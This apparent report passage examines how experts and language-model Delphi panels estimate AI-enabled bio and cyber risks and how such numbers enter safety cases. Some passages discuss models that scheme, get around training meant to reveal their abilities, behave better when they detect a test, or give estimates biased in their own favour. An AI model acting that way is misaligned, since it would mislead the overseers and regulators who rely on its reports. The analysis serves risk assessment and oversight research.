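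People may also have had good reasons not to raise their estimates. Someone who expects AI to beat virologists in the 2030s will probably imagine a 2030s model, with all the other abilities it would have by then. If a model passes the test in 2025 without those abilities, an analyst who used the earlier survey's 1.5 percent would overestimate the risk. Analysts can guard against this by specifying in the question when the model passes the test and what else it can and cannot do.

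The later survey also covered a trial that directly measured practical help from AI. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models available in mid-2025.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
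| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual share who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Within months of a model outscoring virologists on a written test, AI gave novices no detectable help in the laboratory. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages mean that five people succeeded without AI and four with it. These counts are clearly incompatible with the forecast of 27 percent, but they are too small to rule out a real doubling of the success rate. The trial involved only novices, so it provides no evidence about how much AI would help a trained biologist.

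After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues also asked what people would estimate if a future trial found a success rate of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without. The median rose to 0.7 percent, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk. This is plausible because a successful attack takes more than laboratory skill. Estimates were also closer together in the second survey, after people had seen both the trial results and each other's forecasts.

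### One overall question or many small ones

SaferAI presented its nine cyber models in the post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. A commenter objected, preferring to describe the AI model to cybersecurity experts in detail and ask them to estimate the annual damage. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) reports a survey closer to the commenter's proposal. When respondents assumed that a certain AI capability was widely available, their median probability of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold.

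SaferAI's researchers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. Research from 1988 to 1996 had also found that splitting a question improved judgements. The researchers feared that if they asked one overall question, each expert would imagine a different scenario without saying so. Splitting the question also shows where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know to decide what to protect. But they conceded that combining the answers might lose any accuracy gained from the narrow questions.

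An invented example with four factors shows how that can happen. Suppose an analyst is unsure whether a new model will help criminals a little or a lot, and gives each possibility a 50 percent chance.

| Factor | Without AI | AI helps a little | AI helps a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Probability of success | 4% | 5% | 20% |
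| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected annual harm | $4 million | $5 million | $160 million |

In the last column, no factor is more than five times its baseline, but the total is 40 times higher. Errors in the factors multiply in the same way. If each of the four estimates is typically within a factor of 2 of the truth and the errors are independent, the product is typically within a factor of 4. If all four errors go the same way, the product can be wrong by a factor of 16. This may well happen, because someone who overrates AI will tend to overrate it in every factor. A direct guess of the total that is usually within a factor of 10 would be less accurate than the product if the errors are independent, but more accurate if they all go the same way.

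Ignoring dependence between the factors causes the same error as averaging the failure rates of two safeguards before multiplying them. If the two outcomes in the table are equally likely, expected harm is the average of $5 million and $160 million, or $82.5 million. Multiplying the separate averages (150 groups, 7.5 attempts, a 12.5 percent chance of success and $300,000 of damage) gives only about $42 million.

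SaferAI's simulation avoids part of this problem. In each run, it takes all the factors from the same expert, so it never mixes one expert's high estimates with another's low ones. But it treats the factors as independent within each expert's ranges. The researchers could model the dependence with more parameters, but experts would have to estimate those too, and might do so badly.

The commenter was mainly concerned about what the four factors leave out. If attacks become very profitable, far more criminals will attempt them, so SaferAI's estimates would be too low. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, governments may step in, and the easiest victims will already have been hit, all of which would make the estimates too high. An expert who answers one overall question can account for all of these effects, at least roughly.

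SaferAI's researchers also said that experts reach consensus more easily on narrow questions. The commenter thought this was a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every factor but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors fit together, and the organiser has settled that by choosing the formula. This objection is right, and it is a reason to ask both kinds of question. If the factors multiply to $40 million and the same experts' direct estimates centre on $400 million, the analyst can ask them what the formula is missing. The separate factors can still help find weak points in an attack, even when the total is unreliable.

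For cyberattacks, the total deserves less trust than the direct estimate until someone has compared both with real losses. Murray and colleagues propose one such check. Their ransomware model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's files. They expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. However, AI models and criminals' habits are changing at the same time, so it would be hard to attribute an increase to any particular level of AI ability.

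### When models outgrow the test

In 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of Cybench. When SaferAI ran its simulations in late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent, and an AI that could solve every task was still hypothetical. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete the whole benchmark, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Cybench therefore no longer meets SaferAI's requirement that the best models score well below the maximum.

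The elicited link between test results and risk breaks down once a model solves every task. Experts had estimated the risk on the assumption that the model could solve nothing harder than a given task, and nobody now knows how much further its ability goes. Every stronger model also gets the same score and therefore the same risk estimate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a case from 2026. An early version of Mythos was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning software flaws into working attacks, but many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were nearly saturated, so much of the difference showed up only on newer benchmarks.

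The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run into the same limit with its own tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of AISI's test suites, even with a cap on how much text they could process. Without the cap, AISI could not have reliably estimated the length of the tasks the models can handle. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the suite covers only some of the relevant skills, so even a perfect score would not mean that a model can carry out any real attack.

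Harder tests keep appearing. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular released one in late June 2026, and quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." But a new benchmark has no link to harm until experts supply one. At SaferAI's pace of eight weeks per scenario, a single human panel would need more than 16 months to work through all nine scenarios, and models might have mastered the new benchmark by then too.

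SaferAI's researchers are trying to add other indicators, including simulated company networks, records of what AI agents did during tests, and incident reports. Trials with human participants may stay useful for longer than puzzles. After seeing Active Site's results, forecasters expected only 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030, so success rates would still have plenty of room to rise even if the forecasters underestimated progress again. But each trial takes months and tests only the models available when it starts.

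## Language models as members of an expert panel

Developers may replace an AI model before a human panel has finished estimating its risks. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), and SaferAI's ransomware panel took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for one scenario. When Lorenz and Fritz put the same scenario to five copies of GPT-5.1, two rounds took eleven minutes and cost $11. An analyst could therefore repeat the exercise for every new model, if the answers are good enough to use.

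### Fifty copies of a small model

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues built a Delphi panel entirely from copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The 50 copies shared 40 roles, such as economist and technology futurist. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after the fifth round.

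Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had posted after the model's training data ended and that had since resolved. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd, even though some of the crowd's forecasts drew on six more months of news. But the panel also gave less extreme probabilities, and a forecaster who gives 30 percent for every question is perfectly calibrated if 30 percent of the events happen. The study compared calibration rather than Brier scores, so it does not show which set of forecasts was more useful.

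The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in a sample safety case would hold up. Seven of the eight answers fell between 62 and 73 percent. Over ten reruns, the answers for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues consider a strength of the method. But those seven defeaters raised quite different doubts, so their similar probabilities suggest that the panel could barely distinguish serious doubts from minor ones. The wording may partly explain this, since one defeater in the published list is that serious attacks "may stay undisclosed", and it is hard to see what could make that false.

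The stopping rule does not suit rare harms. The five experts in the earlier pooling example gave probabilities from 0.1 to 10 percent, a hundredfold range. But the standard deviation of their answers is only about 4 percentage points, so this pipeline would have counted them as a consensus after the first round.

The weights are a bigger problem. Each copy's weight is inversely proportional to how much its answers varied between rounds. Suppose one copy's answers are 9, 10 and 11 percent over three rounds, while another reads the others' arguments and moves from 10 to 30 to 50. The first gets twenty times the weight of the second, whichever is closer to the truth. If the formula is applied literally, a copy that never changed its answer gets infinite weight. The rounds are meant to let panelists learn from each other, but this rule gives less weight to those who change their answers as a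 result. Cooke's Classical Model instead weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers.

### Why copies add so little

Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, and copies of one model make many of the same ones. If *n* panelists are equally accurate, each with an expected squared error of σ², and any two panelists' errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected squared error of their average is

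σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors of fifty copies of a model have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their estimates has an expected squared error of 0.804 σ², where σ² is the expected squared error of one copy. The average of two equally accurate experts with uncorrelated errors would do better, at 0.5 σ². A reader could also easily mistake the copies' close agreement for certainty.

Nobody has measured the correlation for questions about catastrophe, but Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the assigned roles affect the answers. On the ransomware questions, different roles played by the same model gave first answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same role played by two different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the panelists saw a summary of the answers, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. In another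 test, replacing five different security specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the result by 2 or 3 points. An analyst who wants variety should therefore use models from several companies before adding more roles.

Adding forecasters can make a panel less accurate. Metaculus found in its spring 2026 tournament that teams of two to ten of the best bots (automated forecasters built on language models) did somewhat better than the best bot alone. Accuracy fell when teams grew beyond ten, because each added bot was a weaker forecaster.

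### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi rounds with language models in five roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and also used a language model as the mediator. Each panelist gave a best guess and a plausible range.

Nobody observes the quantities such a panel estimates. For example, if the panel estimates how often criminals with a certain AI model would succeed, one year's attacks are compatible with many underlying success rates. Lorenz and Fritz therefore look for tests that any reliable estimator would have to pass.

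One way to test a panel of language models is to have it estimate similar quantities whose values are known. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed a panel the other agents' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. On three benchmarks, the estimates of panels built from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. The models had not simply memorized the results, since on Cybench their errors were roughly three to four times larger when they had to recall a score without seeing the others.

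These correlations are impressive, but they come from a single round of estimates, so they don't show whether the Delphi discussion helps. The BountyBench correlations, 0.95 and 0.97, are also high largely because AI agents repair software flaws far more often than they find them, which is an easy difference to predict. Guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. On CyberGym, the third benchmark, the panels made their largest errors for agents that had outscored every agent the panels were shown.

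The other test is whether estimates respond properly to evidence. The correlation within each type of task ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 with full information, but from −0.40 to 0.30 when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks. Most of the difference came from knowing which agent was which. But estimates can move in the right direction by the wrong amount. In a repeat of the 2018 ice-sheet study, Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 a few years of newer observations, which differed from the earlier trend by fractions of a millimetre. Its median estimate of sea-level rise by 2300 under strong warming fell by a fifth, from 118 to 94 centimetres. They do not claim that this was the right adjustment.

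The panelists' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. They contained the true benchmark score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated intervals, as a safety case would if it compared the top of such a range with a risk limit. They consider disagreement between models, and between first-round answers, a better guide to uncertainty.

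### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. In the malware study by Murray and colleagues, GPT-5.1's estimates differed by an average of 5 percentage points from those of the more worried human group. The two human groups were 16.6 points apart, so a model could not agree with both, and nobody knows which was right.

In the ransomware study, the models' probabilities were close to the human medians, but their counts were not. The table shows the median answers for the most capable AI that the panels considered.

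| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product of the two | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Choosing Opus instead of GPT-5.1 multiplies the estimated number of attacks by about 19. The models' written reasons don't explain the gap, because both mentioned the same obstacles, such as police action and a saturated market for ransom.

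One disagreement between the human and model panels came from the wording of a question. The experts' worksheet listed the share of victims who pay (30 percent) and the average amount they pay ($550,000), followed by a question about the average ransom. The human panel started from $550,000. Four of the five panelists in each model's panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, which was a fair reading. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to specify victims who pay, every model panelist started within 6 percent of $550,000. A human panel can also expose an ambiguity, but reconvening one is much harder than rerunning a model panel.

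Feedback can also lead a panelist to abandon a correct answer, as happened on the same question. One Opus panelist had read the question as intended and estimated $575,000. After seeing the other answers, it cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side". A GPT-5.1 panelist in the same position kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had understood the question differently.

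In the ice-sheet study, the models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median. The two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that model panels give similar answers to human panels near known baselines but diverge on distant extrapolations and open-ended counts. Estimating the risk of catastrophe usually involves both distant extrapolation and open-ended counts.

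That is one reason passing these tests does not establish accuracy on rare catastrophes. Another is that an average error of 5 percentage points, which is small for benchmark scores that range from 0 to 90 percent, is 500 times the size of a risk of 1 in 10,000. The benchmark panels also saw the scores of similar agents, but there are no similar catastrophes to show a panel estimating these risks. Agreement with human experts is little evidence of accuracy, because those experts have no record on such events either and the models may have learned from their published opinions.

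### How well current models forecast

On ordinary questions about world events, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The cleanest comparison comes from Metaculus, which gives its professional forecasters and the bots the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points. Individual people still have a slight edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

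The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reached a similar conclusion on the institute's own benchmark. It compared the newest systems with superforecasts collected in 2024, and the institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that usually improve their results. It also notes that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices that model had been shown.

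A language model's good score on forecasting questions with a market price is weak evidence that it can forecast questions without one. Copying the price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but nobody trades on whether a particular AI model will cause an epidemic. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much ForecastBench's own baseline models depend on prices. On a scale where always answering "50 percent" scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The leading systems have search tools that these baseline models lack, so they would probably score higher than 51.5 without a price.

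Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he now thinks their main advantage is that they can do research people don't have time for. For example, one system read election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Such research helps most where records exist. It would help an analyst find every reported ransomware attack, but there are no records to find for types of catastrophe that have never happened.

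### Mixed panels

Barrett and colleagues think a panel of people and models would do better than their own panel. They suggest showing human experts the models' forecasts and reasons, which the experts could correct using recent news and specialist knowledge. If a human panel and a model panel are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the two reduces the expected squared error by a quarter. Adding fifty more copies of the same model would barely reduce it.

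The benefit depends on keeping the human and model estimates separate at first. People who see a model's estimate before making their own may anchor on it, so the organiser should collect the human answers first, as in the first round of IDEA. The organiser should also ask which AI tools the experts used, because experts who consulted the same chatbot are less independent than they look. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research and analysis.

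If the pooling rule gives equal weight to each of six people and fifty copies of one model, the model gets 89 percent of the weight. It makes more sense to average the copies first and count the result as one panelist. An organiser can also publish the answers side by side without pooling them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for political events, listing forecasts and reasons from three AI forecasting companies beside an expert panel's medians. As the events resolve, readers can see which forecasts were more accurate.

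### Whether AI should help to judge AI

Many people will object to AI systems supplying the probabilities by which others judge AI systems safe, partly on the grounds that this is circular. In their checklist, Barrett and colleagues warn against any step in a safety case that relies on the conclusion it is meant to support. If the conclusion is that a model does not deceive its testers, that model's estimate is useful only if the conclusion is already true. One of the eight defeaters Barrett and colleagues put to GPT-4o-mini was that models scheme and get around the training meant to reveal their abilities. The model gave this defeater 19 percent, by far the lowest figure of the eight. The low figure may only reflect what people had written by 2023, but the answer alone is not enough to rule out a bias in the model's favour.

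A developer with an interest in the outcome could rerun a panel for $11 at a time until it likes the result. Barrett and colleagues' panel estimated a 67 percent chance that developers have too little incentive to shut a system down, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. The lowest of ten runs would typically be about 58 percent, and changing the model or the wording could shift the figure much further. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to register the models, questions and number of runs in advance, or by having an outside assessor run the panel.

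Defenders of the method can reply that human experts have interests too, and that a model panel is easier to inspect. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to reason towards the conclusion they want, and recommend bringing in outside challengers to look for flaws. A challenger could give the same questions to another company's models. They could also describe the system as a rival's product and see whether the estimate changes, a check that can't be run on a human panel once it has disbanded.

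Inspection has limits, though, because a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a number is sound. In the ransomware study, the Opus panelists' written reasons mentioned only "modest increases" and the like. The decision to start from $165,000 appeared in the longer record of the model's reasoning, which a reader of the final report would not normally see. Across all the ransomware answers, the kinds of argument a panelist used explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the estimates, beyond what the question and the panel already explained.

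Accountability for the result also matters. NRC guidance asks experts to attach their names to their judgements, and a language model has no reputation or licence to lose. A named person can take responsibility for a model's estimate, but only after checking it, which uses up some of the time saved.

The objection is strongest when a model's number would make a system look safer. A developer could use language models freely to find ambiguous questions, suggest defeaters and fill in the less important parts of a risk model, and let their estimates trigger further investigation. If a model panel puts a risk at 1 in 100 and the human experts put it at 1 in 10,000, the humans should have to explain why. If the figures are reversed, the developer should not use the panel's estimate to overrule the human experts. Under this rule, a biased or deceptive model could still fail to flag a risk, but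 the developer could not use its estimate to dismiss a concern the human experts had raised.

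## Using elicited numbers in a safety case

Once a panel has produced its estimates, the developer has to decide where to use them in the safety case. Suppose the company with the chat model wants to convince a regulator that the chance of someone using the model in an attack that kills at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The company could use an expert's probability in four places in the case.

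| Where the number enters | Example |
|---|---|
| Inside a claim | The annual risk of such an attack is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Strength of a piece of evidence | If the filters were weak, the testers would still have had a 30 percent chance of finding no way past them |
| Chance that a defeater holds | There is a 40 percent chance that the filters work much worse in Arabic |
| Confidence in the whole | The company is 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 |

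Barrett and colleagues worked through a sample AI safety case with Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) developed for safety-critical systems in general. Developers first check that each step of the argument follows logically. Challengers then look for defeaters, and the developer either resolves them or explains why the remaining doubt is acceptable. No one assigns probabilities to the claims until these steps are complete.

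Under this method, an unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, even if experts think it unlikely to hold. Its probability still helps decide what to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues rank defeaters by how likely they are to hold, how much they would damage the argument and how much work they would take to settle. A 40 percent doubt about Arabic that the company can test in a week should come before a 5 percent doubt that would take a year to test.

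Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers that mainly want to establish a probability to include it in the claim and argue for it there. This requires a risk model because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, safety cases don't themselves provide estimates of how likely or severe a harm is. Makers of cars and aircraft software can also follow a standard that matches the amount of checking to the level of risk, but there is no such standard for advanced AI.

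### How much the evidence adds

An expert who gives a claim a high probability may have been nearly sure of it before seeing any evidence. Barrett and colleagues therefore compare P(C | E), the probability of claim C given evidence E, with P(C), its probability beforehand. Two measures do this directly:

Keynes = log(P(C | E) / P(C))

Eells = P(C | E) − P(C).

Good's measure leaves out the starting probability and asks how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

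Good = log(P(E | C) / P(E | not C)).

Suppose outside testers spend a month trying to get past the company's filters and fail. Two experts agree that this result was 90 percent likely if the filters are good enough and 30 percent likely if they are not, but they started with different probabilities that the filters are good enough.

| | Expert who started at 80 percent | Expert who started at 98 percent |
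|---|---|---|
| Probability after the test | 92.3 percent | 99.3 percent |
| Keynes (natural logarithm) | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Eells | 12.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Good (natural logarithm) | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The second expert's 99.3 percent is higher, but that expert was already at 98 percent before the test, so a reviewer should ask where the 98 percent came from. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an invented example in which a program that passes its tests has a 99.49 percent chance of being correct, yet an incorrect program would have a 33 percent chance of passing the same tests. If the developer first checks that the specification is easy to test against, that chance falls to 13 percent.

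Further evidence adds most support for a claim when it would be surprising if the claim were false. If one English-speaking team has failed to get past the filters, a similar team will probably fail too, whether or not the filters work in Arabic. The company would learn more from a failed attempt by Arabic speakers.

### Seven components that must all hold

Confidence in the whole case depends on how doubts about its parts combine. Barrett and colleagues examined a claim that, if a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack appeared, the developer would detect it and take its model offline within seven days. The developer would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The claim depends on seven components. Each of the three steps needs a piece of evidence and an assumption that the evidence applies, and the seventh component is an assumption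 that the steps follow one another without delay.

If all seven have the same probability *p* of being sound, and they are independent, the probability that all of them hold is *p*⁷. For 95 percent confidence overall,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927.

The other method adds up the doubts. It is more cautious, because it gives the lowest possible confidence however the components depend on each other:

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.9929.

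With either method, the developer needs about 99.3 percent confidence in every component. With 95 percent in each, overall confidence would be 70 percent by the first method and 65 percent by the second. This is only a fragment of a safety case, and a case with 70 such components would need about 99.93 percent confidence in each.

No panel can currently show that its members can tell 99.3 percent from 98 percent. An expert would have to answer about 410 questions correctly in a row to support a claim of 99.3 percent accuracy at the usual confidence level, and few elicitations include more than 20 seed questions. Barrett and colleagues also used more ordinary illustrative probabilities, between 60 and 90 percent for the three pieces of evidence. Multiplying these gave about 20 percent confidence in the seven-day claim, and adding the doubts gave zero confidence.

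Both methods also penalize thoroughness. A developer gets a worse score for splitting a vague step into three explicit ones, because the assessor then counts three doubts instead of one, and a better score for leaving out an awkward assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this by raising the result by hand, but these corrections are subjective. As with the factors of a risk model, an assessor can also ask experts to judge the whole argument directly and investigate any large gap between their answer and the calculated result.

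### When a second argument helps

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use. Their example, adapted here, shows that the confidence three supporting claims give depends on how the claims are related. The claims have individual confidences of 90, 85 and 80 percent.

| How the three claims are related | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other | At least 55 percent |
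| All must hold, and they are independent | 61 percent |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the danger | 85 percent |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but their weaknesses overlap completely | 90 percent |
| Each supports the whole conclusion for independent reasons | 99.7 percent |

In the last row, the conclusion is in doubt only if all three arguments fail, so multiplying their doubts gives 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.3 percent. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare this with running several versions of a program in the hope that they won't all fail together. The new method doesn't help the seven-day claim, because each of its steps depends on the one before. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that the original multiplication was right for that claim.

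An AI developer might argue both that its model cannot plan an attack and that its monitoring would catch an attempt. If the doubts about these arguments are 5 and 10 percent and are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 0.5 percent. If 3 percentage points of each doubt come from the same worry, that the model behaves better when it detects a test, that chance rises to about 3.1 percent, roughly six times as high. Anyone who elicits the two doubts separately also has to ask how likely both arguments are to fail for the same reason.

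Bloomfield and Rushby account for doubt about independence by multiplying the combined confidence by the confidence that the arguments are independent. This can make the result lower than the confidence from one argument alone. In their example, testing alone gives 95 percent confidence, and an independent analysis raises this to 99.5 percent. If the assessor is only 90 percent sure that the two are independent, the formula gives 89.5 percent, because it assumes that the conclusion has no support if independence fails. If a failure of independence only made the analysis worthless, the 95 percent from testing would remain, and overall confidence would be 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 percent.

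### What 95 percent confidence leaves open

Suppose the company has done all this and is 95 percent confident that the annual risk is at most 1 in 10,000. A regulator may want to know what total risk that allows. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) answers this with conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst about everything an expert has not stated.

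Let the expert be confident to degree 1 − *x* that the risk is at most *y*. In the worst case consistent with that statement, the risk is exactly *y* whenever the claim is true, and the harm is certain whenever it is false. The total probability of harm is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With *x* at 5 percent and *y* at 1 in 10,000, the total is 5.01 percent, about 500 times the limit. Making *y* smaller hardly helps, because the doubt, *x*, makes up nearly all of it. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, the company could argue for a stricter claim of 1 in 100,000, but it would need 99.991 percent confidence in that claim.

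Bishop and colleagues found the bound too severe to use by itself, but it falls quickly as a system builds a record of use without failure. With 99 percent confidence that a safety system fails at most once in 2,000 uses, the worst-case failure probability is about 1 percent. After 50 uses without failure, it is about 0.06 percent. But for a yearly risk of catastrophe, each trial takes a year. In the company's case, ten years without a catastrophe would reduce the bound from 5 percent to about 0.19 percent. Reducing it to twice the limit would take about 190 years without a catastrophe, and the company will have replaced the model long before then.

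This is a serious objection to numerical safety cases for catastrophes, and there are three replies to it. The simplest is that a false claim seldom makes disaster certain. Bloomfield and Rushby give a general formula for the earlier calculation, in which a false claim meant a risk of 1 in 10,000:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not ok.

P_ok is confidence in the argument, R_ok is the risk if the argument is right, and R_not ok is the risk if it is wrong. If the company is 95 percent confident in an argument that puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, the total risk stays within the limit of 1 in 10,000 as long as R_not ok is below about 1 in 550. For biological attacks, one rough figure for R_not ok is 1.5 percent, the probability biosecurity experts gave for a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 if AI matched virologists. The total risk would then be about 1 in 1,300, nearly eight times the limit,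 though the 1.5 percent covers epidemics from every source, not just one company's model.

An analyst can also ask the expert for more of their beliefs. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the expert specifies more beliefs. If the expert is also 99.9 percent sure that the risk is below 1 in 100, the company's bound falls from 5 percent to 0.16 percent. But this improvement depends entirely on the 99.9 percent figure, and people are poor judges of probabilities this extreme.

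The remaining reply applies to systems that may have no faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert is more comfortable judging the chance that a simple system is perfect than the chance that a complicated one has a tiny failure rate. A developer could similarly ask how likely a model is to lack a dangerous ability altogether. Before testing, though, this does little to improve the bound, because the bound must still include all of the remaining doubt.

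The objection therefore does not rule out numerical safety cases. But whether a case uses numbers or only words, the developer has to estimate the risk if its argument is wrong, which is close to the question AI experts disagree on most.

British regulators faced a milder version of this problem in the early 1990s with the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The original design required the main protection software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and experts could not agree that the evidence showed it would meet this requirement. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant had a simpler backup system that could be trusted more. The regulators accepted that figure, and extensive testing later supported it. An AI developer can likewise add an independent safeguard, so that nobody has to prove an extreme claim about the model.

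### Deciding when estimates and limits both vary

A regulator may also have to decide when experts disagree about the risk and members of the public disagree about the limit. The five experts in the section on pooling put the annual probability of a harm at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3 and 10 percent. Suppose each is equally likely to be right. The regulator's limit is 2 percent, but five members of a public panel would set it at 0.2, 0.8, 2, 5 and 20 percent. The table shows the results of four decision rules for these numbers, and for a version of the system with safeguards that halve every expert's estimate.

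| The regulator accepts the system if ... | Original system | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| the mean estimate is below 2 percent | 2.9 percent: reject | 1.5 percent: accept |
| the 95th percentile is below 2 percent | 10 percent: reject | 5 percent: reject |
| the chance that the risk exceeds 2 percent is at most 25 percent | 40 percent: reject | 20 percent: accept |
| the mean estimate is below most of the five stated limits | Below 2 of 5: reject | Below 3 of 5: accept |

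The mean is the right basis for a limit on expected deaths, for the same reasons that favour it when pooling estimates. But a mean of 1.5 percent can be consistent with a one in five chance that the true risk is 5 percent. A regulator who could find out within six months which expert is right might prefer to wait.

The 95th percentile rule allows a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit, so it leaves the same gap as 95 percent confidence. For example, a system might have a 96 percent chance of being almost harmless and a 4 percent chance of carrying a risk of one in two. It would pass at the 95th percentile, although its mean risk is 2 percent. The rule also lets one careless panelist block any system when the panel is small, because the 95th percentile of five experts' answers is the highest answer. Using each expert's full range would help, but experts' ranges are usually too narrow.

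Counting how many stated limits a system meets works like a vote. In the example, the member who would accept only 0.2 percent is outvoted even after the safeguards, and may be among the people most exposed. The result also depends on how the regulator summarizes the experts' estimates. The median estimate of 1 percent is below three of the five limits, so the original system would have passed if the regulator had used the median.

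For a severe harm, it is reasonable to require the mean risk estimate to be below the limit, and to investigate before release if there is a high chance that the risk exceeds it. Someone with the authority to decide should choose a single limit. The spread of stated limits can then show how controversial the decision is. Here the original system fails three of the five limits and the improved one fails two, so a verdict on either system would lack broad support.

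### Arguments against using numbers

Many safety engineers distrust the use of numbers in safety cases. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. Some doubted that anyone can reduce a large amount of qualitative information to one trustworthy figure.

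Their doubts have some support. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. In one example, confidence that a system was safe depended on having a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 percent to 0.01 percent, confidence in safety fell only from 90 to 86 percent.

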